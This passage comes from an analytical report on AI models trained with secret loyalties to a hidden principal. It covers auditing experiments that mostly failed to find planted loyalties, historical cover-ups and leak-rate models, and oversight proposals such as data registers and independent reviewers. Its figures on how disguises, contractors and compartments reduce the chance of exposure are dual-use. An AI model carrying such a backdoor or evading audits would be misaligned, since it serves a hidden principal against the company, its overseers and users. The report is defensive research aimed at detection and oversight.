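| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The auditors found nothing without the politician's name, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When they had the name, they got a revealing reply only 3% to 6% of the time. The best technique was asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts (17%).

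Five of the 150 replies revealed the loyalty, and the researchers could recognise them because they had planted it. One genuine confession would be enough for an auditor who could recognise it, but models under pressure often invent hidden objectives. Even the AI judge, which had a full description of the loyalty, was wrong about roughly a third of the replies it flagged. An auditor who knew only the politician's name would have more trouble telling a real confession from an invented one.

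Longer conversations led by an automated auditor did not solve the problem. At the first four levels of knowledge, the auditor's scores barely distinguished the trained models from untrained ones. When the auditor knew everything, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three trained models. But they also saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty, possibly because it was bad at refusing extreme requests.

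These are small models with one very narrow loyalty, and 30 replies per technique is a small sample. A broader loyalty would affect behavior in more situations and might be easier to find. The experiment still shows that a model can pass a fairly varied set of tests while staying loyal to someone the testers did not think of.

### Testing likely principals one by one

A secret loyalty has a weakness that most other faults in a model lack, because it must favour somebody in particular. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". In May 2026 Banerjee, who co-wrote the policy report on tampering with models, argued that the people worth worrying about are few enough to list, and that auditors can test a model for loyalty to each of them.

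His list includes senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. He estimates that about 25 of these are high priorities. Counting every technical insider with access to training systems would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority people. He also expects a secretly loyal model to misbehave in fairly predictable ways, so realistic tests could provoke the misbehavior.

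Lamerton and Roger's results support part of this. In their fixed tests, knowing the principal's name was more useful than knowing the condition that activated the loyalty. They also showed that an auditor can confirm a suspicion with a matched comparison of names. They told the auditor the activation condition and asked the 7-billion-parameter model the same kinds of question about the real principal and four other politicians. The real principal's name produced a revealing reply in 18% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for the other names.

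The difficulty is that an auditor has to try conditions as well as names. The total number of conversations is

names × possible conditions × conversations for each combination

With 25 names, one condition and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor needs 500 conversations. With 100 plausible conditions, the total rises to 50,000, and if there are also 2,000 names, it reaches four million. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search over even a moderately broad range of possibilities too expensive. That seems right for 2,000 names, but a large AI company could probably afford 50,000 automated conversations, so cost is a weaker objection to Banerjee's list of 25.

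False alarms are a further problem. In the comparison of names, the 18% rate amounts to nine revealing replies in 50 attempts. If an auditor tests the names of 24 other people to whom the model has no loyalty, and each attempt has an 8% chance of producing a loyal-looking reply, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one name reaches nine by luck. The auditor could then question the model further about the few highest scorers. With 2,000 such names, about 33 would reach nine by luck, and the second round would be much larger.

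A more serious limitation is that the comparison worked when the auditor already knew the activation condition. When the automated auditor knew only the principal's name, it found no meaningful difference between the real principal and the other politicians. Banerjee's list therefore addresses only the principal's identity. For the activation condition, he has to rely on his expectation that the misbehaviour will be predictable. That expectation may be correct for a model that helps a chief executive seize power, since few situations would offer the chance, but it is less convincing for a model that quietly protects someone's reputation, which it could do in answer to almost any question about them.

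The list also depends on who writes it. An audit controlled by the chief executive might leave him out, and even an honest auditor could include him but miss his lesser-known companies.

### What the training data adds

An auditor who can read the training data doesn't have to guess what might activate a hidden behaviour, because the examples that taught it may be in the files. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how much this helps in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They studied customers who further train a company's model to remove its safeguards, using data in which each example looks harmless. An AI auditor had to distinguish eight such attacks from five innocent training jobs, so unlike the four human teams, it had to determine whether anything was wrong.

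The researchers compared auditors with different kinds of access, allowing false alarms on 1% of the innocent audits. An auditor that could only question the models detected 1.4% of the attacks, and one that could only read the data detected 23.1%. An auditor that could do both detected 20.3%, slightly less than with the data alone. One with every available tool detected 56.2%.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a company that checked 1,000 innocent training jobs and one harmful one would expect to investigate about ten false alarms. It would have only slightly better than an even chance of catching the harmful job.

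Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used a model's own training data to build an add-on that made the model describe what it had learned. This add-on detected all seven of the behaviours they had planted. The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues missed some of the seven and reported wrong behaviours instead. Seven behaviours is a small sample, but the result suggests that an auditor with both the model and its training data can do considerably better than one with the model alone.

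Lamerton and Roger's most hopeful result also came from examining data. They asked an AI monitor to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were, from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for. When an eighth of the data was planted, the monitor gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of which were planted. When about 3% was planted, it gave its top rating to three conversations, and the one planted conversation among them would have been enough to start an investigation.

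However, the planted conversations encouraged violence and other serious harm, so each was alarming by itself. Data that slightly favoured the gentler of two answers about one executive might contain no conversation that deserved a rating above 1. A monitor that rates conversations one at a time would miss that slant, as would an annotator. Some research finds that data can carry traits its readers do not notice.

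An auditor with copies of the model from before and after a stage of training can look for changes without reading the data at all. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. Kocher and colleagues run both copies on the same ordinary web text and calculate, for each word,

change = score after training − score before training

They then list the words that most often show the largest score increases. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated texts. In a model with planted biases, one pass of this method produced words related to about a third of the biases. A principal's name could appear on such a list, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess it. But a loyalty that hardly affects ordinary text might not raise the name's score enough to be noticed.

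This method requires both copies of the model. Few people outside a company would have them, and most annotators would not. A suspicious annotator could usually only question the public version of the model, and that kind of access did worst in these experiments.

### Whether contributors see through a cover story

None of these experiments tested whether employees see through a cover story. The searchers' instructions said or implied that a model or its data might be bad, and searching was their only task. An annotator following a "brand safety" guideline, by contrast, has a quota to meet and an innocent explanation for what they see. Many of the searchers were also AI systems, which do not worry about losing a job or talk informally with colleagues.

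Researchers could study this directly by hiring annotators for a rating task whose guideline favours one invented company. One group would get no reason for the rule, another a false reason, and a third a true but incomplete one. The researchers could count how many annotators pointed out the favouritism unprompted, how many items they had rated by then, and how many could name the favoured company when asked at the end. They would have to deceive participants and tell them the truth afterwards, as psychology experiments sometimes do. The study would be harder to run with the engineers who choose and combine data sets, because few people do that work and they would probably recognise an artificial project.

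## When a disguise held and when it failed

Most of the projects compared in the table hid their purpose for more than a year, either from the people doing the work or from colleagues nearby. The numbers of people who knew the real purpose are the least reliable entries, because in most cases nobody counted.

| Project | People involved | People witting | What the rest heard | How long it held | First break |
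|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 485,000 by August 1945 | No count; perhaps a few per cent | Almost nothing, except that it was secret war work | About 3 years | Soviet spies; most workers learned from the news of Hiroshima |
| *Glomar Explorer* | More than 3,000 engineers and builders | No count | The ship would mine the seabed | A little over 4 years | A reporter heard a code name in 1973; the press published the story in 1975 |
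| MKULTRA's outside research | 185 researchers and assistants at about 80 institutions | A minority | Independent foundations or donors were paying | More than 20 years | Senate inquiries in 1975, then payment records in 1977 |
| National Student Association | Student governments at more than 300 colleges | About 30 officers, plus some staff and spouses | Foundations were paying | About 15 years | The president told his fundraiser, who went to a magazine |
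| Volkswagen | No count, within a staff of about 10,000 | Dozens by 2015 | Little; the software's name was "acoustic function" | About 9 years | Road tests by a university |
| Project Maven image labelling | No count | No count | The task's immediate use, but not the customer | 5 months inside Google, 16 for the crowd workers | Google employees told one another |
| Dragonfly | At least 215 full-time, plus reviewers and others | Most of about 300 | Nothing; staff had to deflect questions | More than 18 months | An insider gave documents to a reporter |

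The number of people who knew does not explain how long each secret lasted. Dozens of people at Volkswagen kept quiet for years, while Dragonfly leaked within two years. Their opinion of the project and what they stood to lose by talking probably mattered more, but seven cases are too few to prove this.

As far as is known, none of the seven disguises first failed because an unwitting worker deduced the project's purpose from their own task. An engineer on the *Glomar Explorer* came close, and the CIA responded by telling him the secret, which gave him a reason to protect it.

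### Grimes's model of leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) turns a common objection to conspiracy theories, that someone would have talked, into a formula. Grimes wanted to show that some popular theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, require too many people to keep quiet for too long.

Suppose N people share a secret, and each has the same small chance p of giving it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p, and all N keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore

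φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the yearly rate of leaks. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate p, he took three secrets that had come out. He assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it became public, and then worked backwards:

- PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013: 30,000 people, 6 years, and a rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year;
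- the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis without properly treating them: 6,700 people, 25 years, and 4.20 in a million;
- the FBI's forensic laboratory, whose examiners gave misleading evidence in criminal cases: 500 people, 6 years, and 245 in a million.

Grimes used the lowest of these rates to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that a secret shared by more than 1,257 people would have more than a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. If the moon landings had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known, there would have been a 95% chance of a leak within 3.7 years.

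*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, soon pointed out that Grimes had mishandled cases in which the number of conspirators changes. His curves for those cases rose and then fell, as if a secret that was already out could become secret again. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016), which left the results for a constant number of people unchanged. In the same online discussion, Martin Robbins objected that three examples can't give a general rate when one is more than 50 times higher than the others, a problem that correcting the formula can't fix.

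The constant case also has a smaller problem. φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a million people know. Replacing φ with the sum of everyone's yearly rates removes this limit and makes almost no difference when the sum is small.

### Counting people who knew nothing

The headcounts are the more serious flaw for anyone judging a disguised project. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the agency's entire staff, and Grimes says that far fewer probably knew about the programme. He deliberately chose the larger number because spreading one exposure over more people gives a lower rate per person. For the FBI, he counted a modern forensic staff of 500, although only 28 examiners worked on the hair analysis central to the scandal.

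If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a yearly rate of about 409 in a million, a hundred times Grimes's figure. If only the 28 hair examiners had known the FBI's secret, the rate would be about 4,400 in a million.

A low leak rate suits Grimes's purpose, which is to show that huge conspiracies fail even on generous assumptions, but it badly misleads anyone who applies it to a small group. At his rate, a secret shared by only eight people would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of coming out within ten years, so the scheme would look almost perfectly safe. At the rate for the 28 examiners, the chance would be 29%.

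In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the most detailed critique of the model, Hagen objects that Grimes also counts whole workforces when he applies it. Hagen sees no reason why every NASA employee would have had to know about a faked landing, and suggests that the number might have been a few hundred. With 300 people instead of 411,000, by Grimes's formula and rate, the chance of a leak would take more than 2,400 years to reach 95%. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, likewise notes that Grimes does not consider conspiracies confined to small groups within organisations. Grimes kept the rate and the method in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), where he counted more than two million telecoms employees as participants in an imagined cover-up about 5G.

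There is no particular reason to expect that the same share of staff knew the work's real purpose in the exposed cases as in the hypothetical ones. If the shares were equal, the two errors would cancel out, because the result depends only on the ratio of the headcounts.

The student association provides a rough check on the rate at which people who know a secret reveal it. If two officers learned the secret each year and kept it, they would have accumulated about 240 person-years of silence in 15 years, with one disclosure at the end. That is about 0.4% per person per year, close to the figure for the hair examiners. The agreement may be luck, and the association's true rate was probably lower because some staff and spouses also knew.

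It is also unclear whose behaviour Grimes measured. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that in all three cases the person who exposed the secret had discovered it and was not a conspirator. The rates therefore partly measure how often people inside an institution discover and report secrets. Unwitting staff on a disguised project could do the same.

### An exposure calculation for two groups

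A model of a disguised project needs separate rates for witting and unwitting people. In an invented example, 8 witting people each expose the scheme at a rate of 0.02 a year, and 200 unwitting people each work it out and expose it at a rate of 0.002. The combined rate is

8 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.002 = 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56 a year

The chance of exposure within a year is then

1 − e^(−0.56) ≈ 43%

If all 208 people knew about the scheme, the combined rate would be 4.16 and the chance of exposure would be 98%. Keeping 200 of them unaware makes the chance much lower, but it still reaches 81% after three years.

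Unwitting staff now account for 0.40 of the remaining risk of 0.56, or 71%. Each is only a tenth as likely as a witting person to expose the scheme, but there are 25 times as many of them.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on the unwitting rate, for which there is very little evidence. If the cover story were ten times as effective, the rate would fall to 0.0002 and the chance of exposure within a year would be 18%. If the rate were 0.01, the chance would be 88%.

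The historical cases suggest that both invented rates may be too high. More than 3,000 people designed and built the *Glomar Explorer*. If each had worked on it for only a year, an unwitting rate of 0.002 would have led to about six exposures, but the published accounts mention none. For witting people, the student association case suggests a rate of at most 0.004 a year. If the rate is 0.004 for the 8 witting people and 0.0002 for the other 200, the combined rate is 0.072 a year, and the scheme has roughly an even chance of lasting ten years. However, the annotators' rate could well be higher than the shipbuilders', because annotators can read the answers they are asked to prefer, while the shipbuilders handled steel that fitted the mining story.

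All of these figures assume that one person's silence or discovery does not affect anyone else's. A shared cover story makes that unrealistic, because 200 people who hear the same explanation will tend to believe it or doubt it together. Suppose the story is equally likely to be good, with an unwitting rate of 0.0002, or poor, with a rate of 0.0038. The average is still 0.002, but the chance that the scheme survives five years rises from 6% to 19%.

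Contact between colleagues makes a disguise harder to maintain. An annotator who has seen fifteen relevant examples may notice nothing, but three such annotators who compare notes have 45 examples between them. One disclosure can also encourage others, as it did inside Google on the day the Dragonfly story appeared.

The number of people who know the secret may also grow. A former State Department official recalls in ADST's oral history that the original plan was to clear only one or two people in his department for the submarine project, besides those who handled the paperwork. He persuaded his superiors to clear far more people for some such programmes so that they would get closer scrutiny. Ross concedes that the argument from leaks cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. A conspiracy to hide a training objective might well need them, because companies often replace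 their models and the people who train them change jobs.

### Leaks that do not end a secret

The Manhattan Project's security records contradict Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, investigators handled more than 1,500 leak cases and about 100 suspected espionage cases, and most workers still did not know what they were building.

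Hagen finds similar problems in Grimes's examples. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's disclosures, AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that the telephone company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he provided proof.

The Tuskegee study was hardly secret, because its researchers published their results in medical journals. Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, exposed it in 1972 after several earlier attempts. A group of Black professionals, some of them from the same service, sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

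Hagen goes too far, however, in claiming that Tuskegee alone disproves the model. He is right that the relevant period is the full 40 years of the deception, which began in 1932, and not just the 25 years Grimes counted after penicillin became an effective treatment. But at Grimes's lowest leak rate, 6,700 people would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so one such case does not contradict the model.

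For a disguise to be exposed, somebody has to speak and somebody able to act has to believe them. If only one disclosure in four had any effect in the invented example, the combined rate would fall from 0.56 to 0.14, and the chance of exposure within a year from 43% to 13%. A company could easily dismiss an annotator's complaint that a guideline feels slanted, but would find it harder to dismiss a reviewer who had counted the judgments for every executive in the file.

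Grimes's model also leaves out exposure by outsiders, such as the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars. According to *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, activists exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against American political groups, by stealing files from an FBI office and giving them to the press.

### Schemes that never came out

The table includes only projects that eventually became public. Leaving out schemes that are still secret can distort any estimate of how long a disguise lasts.

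Suppose 1,000 schemes start at the same time, each with an exposure rate of 0.05 a year, so they last 20 years on average. After ten years, about 39% have been exposed, and those lasted an average of 4.6 years. A historian who studied only the exposed schemes might conclude that disguises usually fail within five years, even though the other 61% are still secret.

Grimes acknowledges that using exposed conspiracies may have made his rates too high. He thinks his cautious choices elsewhere probably outweigh this, and points out that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed case, so it can't show whether the rates are too high. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, observes that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, even if there are many.

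Unwitting staff may stop schemes more often than the table suggests, because there may be no public record when an engineer questions a strange data set and a nervous manager quietly drops the project. Government projects are also probably easier to study than corporate ones, because governments declassify some old files and companies have no similar duty.

Coady also points out that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, because it may need secrecy only until it achieves its aim. The Manhattan Project had built its bombs before most of its workers learned what they were working on, and the *Glomar Explorer* had already recovered part of the submarine when its cover story failed. A secretly loyal model would need to escape detection only until it had done what its principal wanted. If it were helping someone seize power, exposing it a year later might make no difference.

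### What carries over to an AI company

Unlike the workers at Oak Ridge, employees of an AI company have not agreed to secret war work. If one of them discovered that the product secretly served the chief executive, they would have no patriotic reason to keep quiet. People who know the secret should therefore reveal it at a higher rate than in wartime. But dozens of Volkswagen engineers kept their company's secret without a patriotic reason, so loyalty to colleagues and fear of losing one's job may be enough to keep people quiet.

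Software engineers can also often look at each other's work, whereas a calutron operator could not inspect another plant's files. This access helps only if someone uses it, and Google's engineers apparently overlooked Dragonfly's code until the leak. Once they knew what to search for, they quickly found a blacklist in it. Shared code and data tools may therefore help less in raising a first suspicion than in providing the kind of proof that made Snowden hard to ignore.

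People who change jobs may be a greater danger to a disguised AI project than they were to the Manhattan Project. According to Wellerstein's figures, 6.6% of the workers operating the Oak Ridge plants left in an average month, but most of them knew little that could give the secret away. An engineer who moves between two AI companies has seen how both do the same job, and may realise that only one keeps a list of names to protect. By contrast, outsiders who saw the *Glomar Explorer* had no real mining ship to compare it with.

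Turnover also increases the number of people who have seen part of the scheme. If a quarter of the 200 unwitting staff in the invented example left and were replaced each year, 400 people would have worked on it after four years. Some former employees might stay quiet because of confidentiality agreements, but they could still make the comparison.

Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model is also open to questioning by anyone once the company releases it. In the invented example, if outsiders found the loyalty at a combined rate of 0.3 a year, the total rate of exposure would rise to 0.86 a year and the chance of exposure within a year to 58%. The real rate would depend on how visible the loyalty was. Users caught Grok 4 consulting Musk's opinions because they could see its searches, whereas Lamerton and Roger's auditors got confirmed confessions from the models only when the auditors knew the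 principal's name.

Routine secrecy at AI companies makes a disguise easier to maintain, because one more restriction would attract little notice. At Google, by contrast, a senior engineer found Dragonfly's secrecy highly unusual.

Much of the work can also go to contractors, who know little about its purpose. Even a contractor who notices a slant may have nobody to report it to. If 150 of the 200 unwitting people were contractors with no realistic chance of exposing the scheme, the combined rate would fall from 0.56 to 0.26, and the chance of exposure within a year would fall from 43% to 23%. Replacing those contractors with AI systems that never raised a concern would have the same effect.

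## Oversight that reaches across compartments

Security specialists want AI companies to compartmentalize more of their work to prevent theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls compartmentalization "the central organizing principle" for protecting a company's research ideas. A company that followed this advice would be harder to steal from, but fewer of its staff could notice a training project's real purpose.

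### The security case for compartments

RAND's report is about the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. A company can keep a finished model, which is a very large file, on guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a short conversation and exists in code, documents and many employees' memories. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed strongly that companies need compartments, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to productivity and collaboration.

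The report describes five levels of protection. Compartments begin informally at level 2, where managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, each compartment has a meaningless codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company monitors what passes between compartments. Level 4 adds separate encryption keys, so a thief who breaks into one compartment cannot read another. At level 5, the most sensitive teams work in separate facilities, and nobody can belong to two of them at once.

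In RAND's example, Dr Chen chooses training data at an imaginary company and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, someone inside the recipe's compartment prepares a summary that leaves the recipe out, and she receives only that summary. At level 5, she doesn't even know who works in that compartment.

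This protects the recipe, but Dr Chen can no longer check what she is told. If the summary recommended more articles about one businessman because they "improved efficiency", she could not easily find out whether they did.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, wants AI companies to prevent secret loyalties by separating the team that shapes a model's values from the team that tests it for hidden aims. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he points out that the first team could teach the model to pass the tests if it could read their code. He admits that he doesn't know exactly how AI companies organise these teams. Forethought also recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI systems can do all the work.

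The kind of separation Davidson recommends only requires the testers to hide their tests from the trainers. The trainers have no similar reason to hide their data from the testers, so a company could follow his advice and still let the testers read everything.

RAND's measures would also help an overseer somewhat. At level 3, the company has to document each compartment's purpose and contents. Level 4 includes compulsory holidays and job rotation, because irregularities may surface when the usual person is away. However, these measures are meant to catch thieves, and a dishonest executive could approve a false description of a compartment's purpose.

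### What Congress learns about secret military programmes

The US government has long had to supervise work that it also compartmentalizes. A *special access programme* is a classified programme with tighter safeguards and access limits than those for other information at the same classification level. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 119* forbids the Department of Defense to start one until it has notified the "defense committees" of Congress and 30 days have passed. The defense committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and the defence subcommittees of the two appropriations committees.

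The same law required two annual reports. One gave the reasons for each new programme, estimated its total cost and identified existing programmes with a similar technology or mission. The other briefly described every programme in the budget, with its milestones, past spending and expected costs. According to a note in the Code, the duty to file these reports ended on 31 December 2021. The note does not mention the duty to notify Congress before a programme starts.

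Requiring a list of similar programmes was sensible because it gave Congress something to compare a new programme with, whereas observers of the *Glomar Explorer* had nothing to compare the ship with.

The Secretary of Defense can leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reason for omitting it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, which is at most 12 legislators counting the subcommittees. The US Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) limits access to these "waived" programmes to the leaders and staff directors of the defence and intelligence committees, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves more people.

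In 1944, Groves's superiors needed money for the Manhattan Project, so they briefed seven members of Congress on it. Twelve is not many more, but the Secretary now has a legal duty to inform the 12. The law also guarantees that some of them belong to the minority party, which has more reason to object.

The department also has internal overseers. Its current policy provides for an oversight committee and a senior review group for all its special access programmes (DoD, 2024).

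### The rule against hiding lawbreaking

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. A classified document must normally identify the official who classified it, the reason for classifying it, and a date or event for its release. Officials may not keep information classified indefinitely.

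People authorised to hold a piece of information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is improper. Their agency must offer them an impartial review, protect them from retribution and tell them that they can appeal to a panel outside the agency.

The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. Someone looking for a hidden training aim has to apply the same idea in reverse, by putting together tasks that look harmless one at a time.

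Secrecy agreements can also deter people from reporting wrongdoing. The U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* extends annual reporting to programmes at other agencies. The section before it requires certain secrecy agreements to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress, or disclosures to an authorised official that are essential to reporting a violation of US law. An AI company could add a similar sentence to every contractor's confidentiality agreement at almost no cost.

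These rights are most useful to people who already know enough to object. A calutron operator at Oak Ridge could not have challenged the secrecy around her work, because she did not know what it concealed.

### The A-12 aircraft

The A-12 was a planned attack aircraft for the US Navy, developed as a special access programme. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the programme was on course. Within weeks the contractors told the Navy that they could not finish the aircraft at the agreed price. A Navy inquiry that year found that the programme's own cost data had already shown serious trouble. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991.

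The Federation of American Scientists cites the A-12 as an example of the "massive, multi-billion dollar failures" among special access programmes. It was one of two programmes that led to audits by an Inspector General. The other was Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defence. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was "adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support".

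Congress knew about the A-12 and had formal power over its budget, but it depended on Cheney's account, and he depended on what the people running the programme told him. A board that learns about training projects only from the chief executive has the same problem, and a chief executive with a covert objective would deliberately mislead it.

An omission in a rulebook can also weaken oversight. FAS's *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017) points out that the Air Force's directive did not acknowledge the Information Security Oversight Office's authority to review its programmes. The office's director, Mark Bradley, called this an error. A programme manager who relied on the directive might not have known that the office had a right to see the programme.

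### A recorded purpose and owner for each data set

An AI company could keep a register of everything it uses to train a model. For each data set or guideline, an entry would state who asked for it, who approved it, what it is for, and which training runs used it and in what proportion. One named person would be responsible for keeping the entry accurate, and the training system would reject any data set without an entry.

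Such a register would probably have caught the misuse of 265.com search data at Google. If the Dragonfly engineers had needed to file an entry to get the data, and the privacy team could have read it, the engineers would have had to explain themselves long before the press reported their work.

A register would not have exposed the *Glomar Explorer*, because the CIA would have entered "mining" as the purpose of every part. An entry could also go out of date, as the name "acoustic function" did at Volkswagen. Entries should therefore expire, and their owners should have to review them whenever the company uses the data for a new model.

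A false entry would still help an investigator, because whoever wrote it would have to say where the explanation came from. In the "brand safety" example, an investigator might trace the story from a team leader who believed it to the chief executive who chose the names. The company should also store copies where the project's managers cannot delete them, so that investigators don't have to rely on luck, as they did with the misfiled MKULTRA accounts.

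### A reviewer who can see every compartment

At Oak Ridge, boxes of uranium that were safe in one room could become dangerous because of the boxes next door. Training data sets can also be safe separately but dangerous together. Somebody has to be able to look at all of them together, and that person should not work for the executives whose projects they review.

Oversight across compartments is the proposed safeguard most likely to have stopped Volkswagen's fraud early. The engineers who objected in 2006 could have taken their objections to someone other than the supervisors who wanted the software. Even without a tip, a competent reviewer might have asked why an acoustic function needed the distance a car had travelled as an input.

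Access is not enough if executives can keep the reviewer out of important meetings, as Zunger believes they did on Dragonfly. The reviewer should therefore report directly to the board and have the right to go to a regulator if the board does nothing. Someone other than the chief executive should appoint and dismiss the reviewer. These protections will still fail if the chief executive controls the board and no regulator is willing to listen.

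Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, the training data, and the code used to produce the data and train the model, including the code's change history. Inserting a secret loyalty may take unusual techniques, which are easier to recognise with all the details. Forethought prefers auditors from outside the company, but if a company refuses to give them full access, it suggests giving an internal team more access than the outsiders. That compromise is weak against a dishonest chief executive, who could dismiss the only people able to see everything.

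Davidson suggests on AXRP that two companies' AI systems could also check each other for secret loyalties. If the companies had trained their systems separately, a loyalty in one would give little reason to expect the same loyalty in the other.

Such a reviewer poses a serious security risk, because a spy would gain more by recruiting this person than almost anyone else in the company. RAND's level 5 forbids staff to work across the most sensitive compartments for that reason, and Klaus Fuchs showed how much one well-informed person can give away. The company can reduce the risk by having two reviewers work together on its premises, where they cannot copy files and everything they open is logged.

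The reviewers could also begin with the register, the guidelines and the preference data, where favouritism towards a person is most likely to be visible. These usually reveal less about a company's best techniques than its research code does. The reviewers would ask for the code only when something needed explaining. They would miss some of the clues that Forethought wants auditors to have, but a company worried about spies would be more likely to accept this.

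### A right to ask what the work is for

Every contributor, including contractors, could have the right to ask the reviewer about the purpose of a task, though the reviewer would not have to reveal it. A useful answer might be, "I have examined this project, and the explanation you were given is true and leaves out nothing you would be likely to object to." The assurance about omissions is essential because the defamation story in the "brand safety" example was true but incomplete.

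If the reviewer could not honestly give that answer, the question should go to the board automatically, with a deadline for a reply. Otherwise the company might tell the reviewer to refuse every such question, much as the CIA learned to neither confirm nor deny, so that an annotator could infer nothing from a refusal.

Staff who ask about the work should also get an answer without having to accept a new secrecy agreement. If a reviewer could tell curious staff the secret and bind them to keep it, as the CIA did with John Hollett on the *Glomar Explorer*, the review would strengthen the disguise.

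This right would have been most useful at Clarifai and on Dragonfly. Clarifai's engineers could have asked in their first week whether the "government initiative" might lead to weapons, instead of waiting about 18 months for Zeiler's answer. Google's engineers could have asked someone to check Beaumont's claim about Sergey Brin without approaching Brin themselves.

A reviewer who took workers' questions would have been little help to the crowd workers on Project Maven, because few of them had any reason to ask. A company could print the reviewer's address at the top of each guideline, but people who suspect nothing will probably ignore it. When people do ask, their questions are evidence. If three annotators at different staffing firms ask about the same list of names, the reviewer learns that all three firms are using the list, which none of the annotators knows.

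### Access rules for executives

As Forethought argues, security measures against secret loyalties must work against even the most senior insiders. A simple rule would require everyone, whatever their rank, to get a second person's approval before changing training data, editing a system prompt, switching off monitoring or using a model without safeguards. The approver must not report to the person making the request.

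Requiring an independent reviewer's approval would stop the chief executive in Kastner's story, because the reviewer could insist on seeing evidence of his supposed spy investigation before agreeing to anything. A second approver might also have stopped the changes to Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025, if xAI was right that employees made them without authorisation.

Requiring two signatures is of little use when both signers want the same thing. Volkswagen would have easily met this requirement, because several managers approved the software through normal channels.

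Forethought also suggests computing a hash of each model immediately after training. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the model's billions of numbers. Changing even one number will almost certainly change the hash, so people who keep copies of the original in several places can check whether anyone has tampered with the model. This check would not detect a loyalty that the model already had when the company computed the hash.

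Executives may increasingly give instructions to AI systems instead of to employees. Forethought recommends training those systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and having people review logs of how staff use them. As with the register, no executive should be able to erase the logs.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. A company can make their removal easier to notice by publishing its access rules and requiring the reviewer to tell the board and a regulator whenever someone suspends one of those rules.

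### Laws and pledges in October 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Developers also cannot use contracts to stop such reports. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, as well as most annotators and data engineers whom the company employs directly.

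A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of AI behaviour. A suspicion that a model would help with a violent seizure of power might qualify, but a suspicion that it protected the chief executive's businesses from criticism probably would not.

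SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update them every month and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. This is a sensible precaution against executives, but it covers only reports from the same small group of employees.

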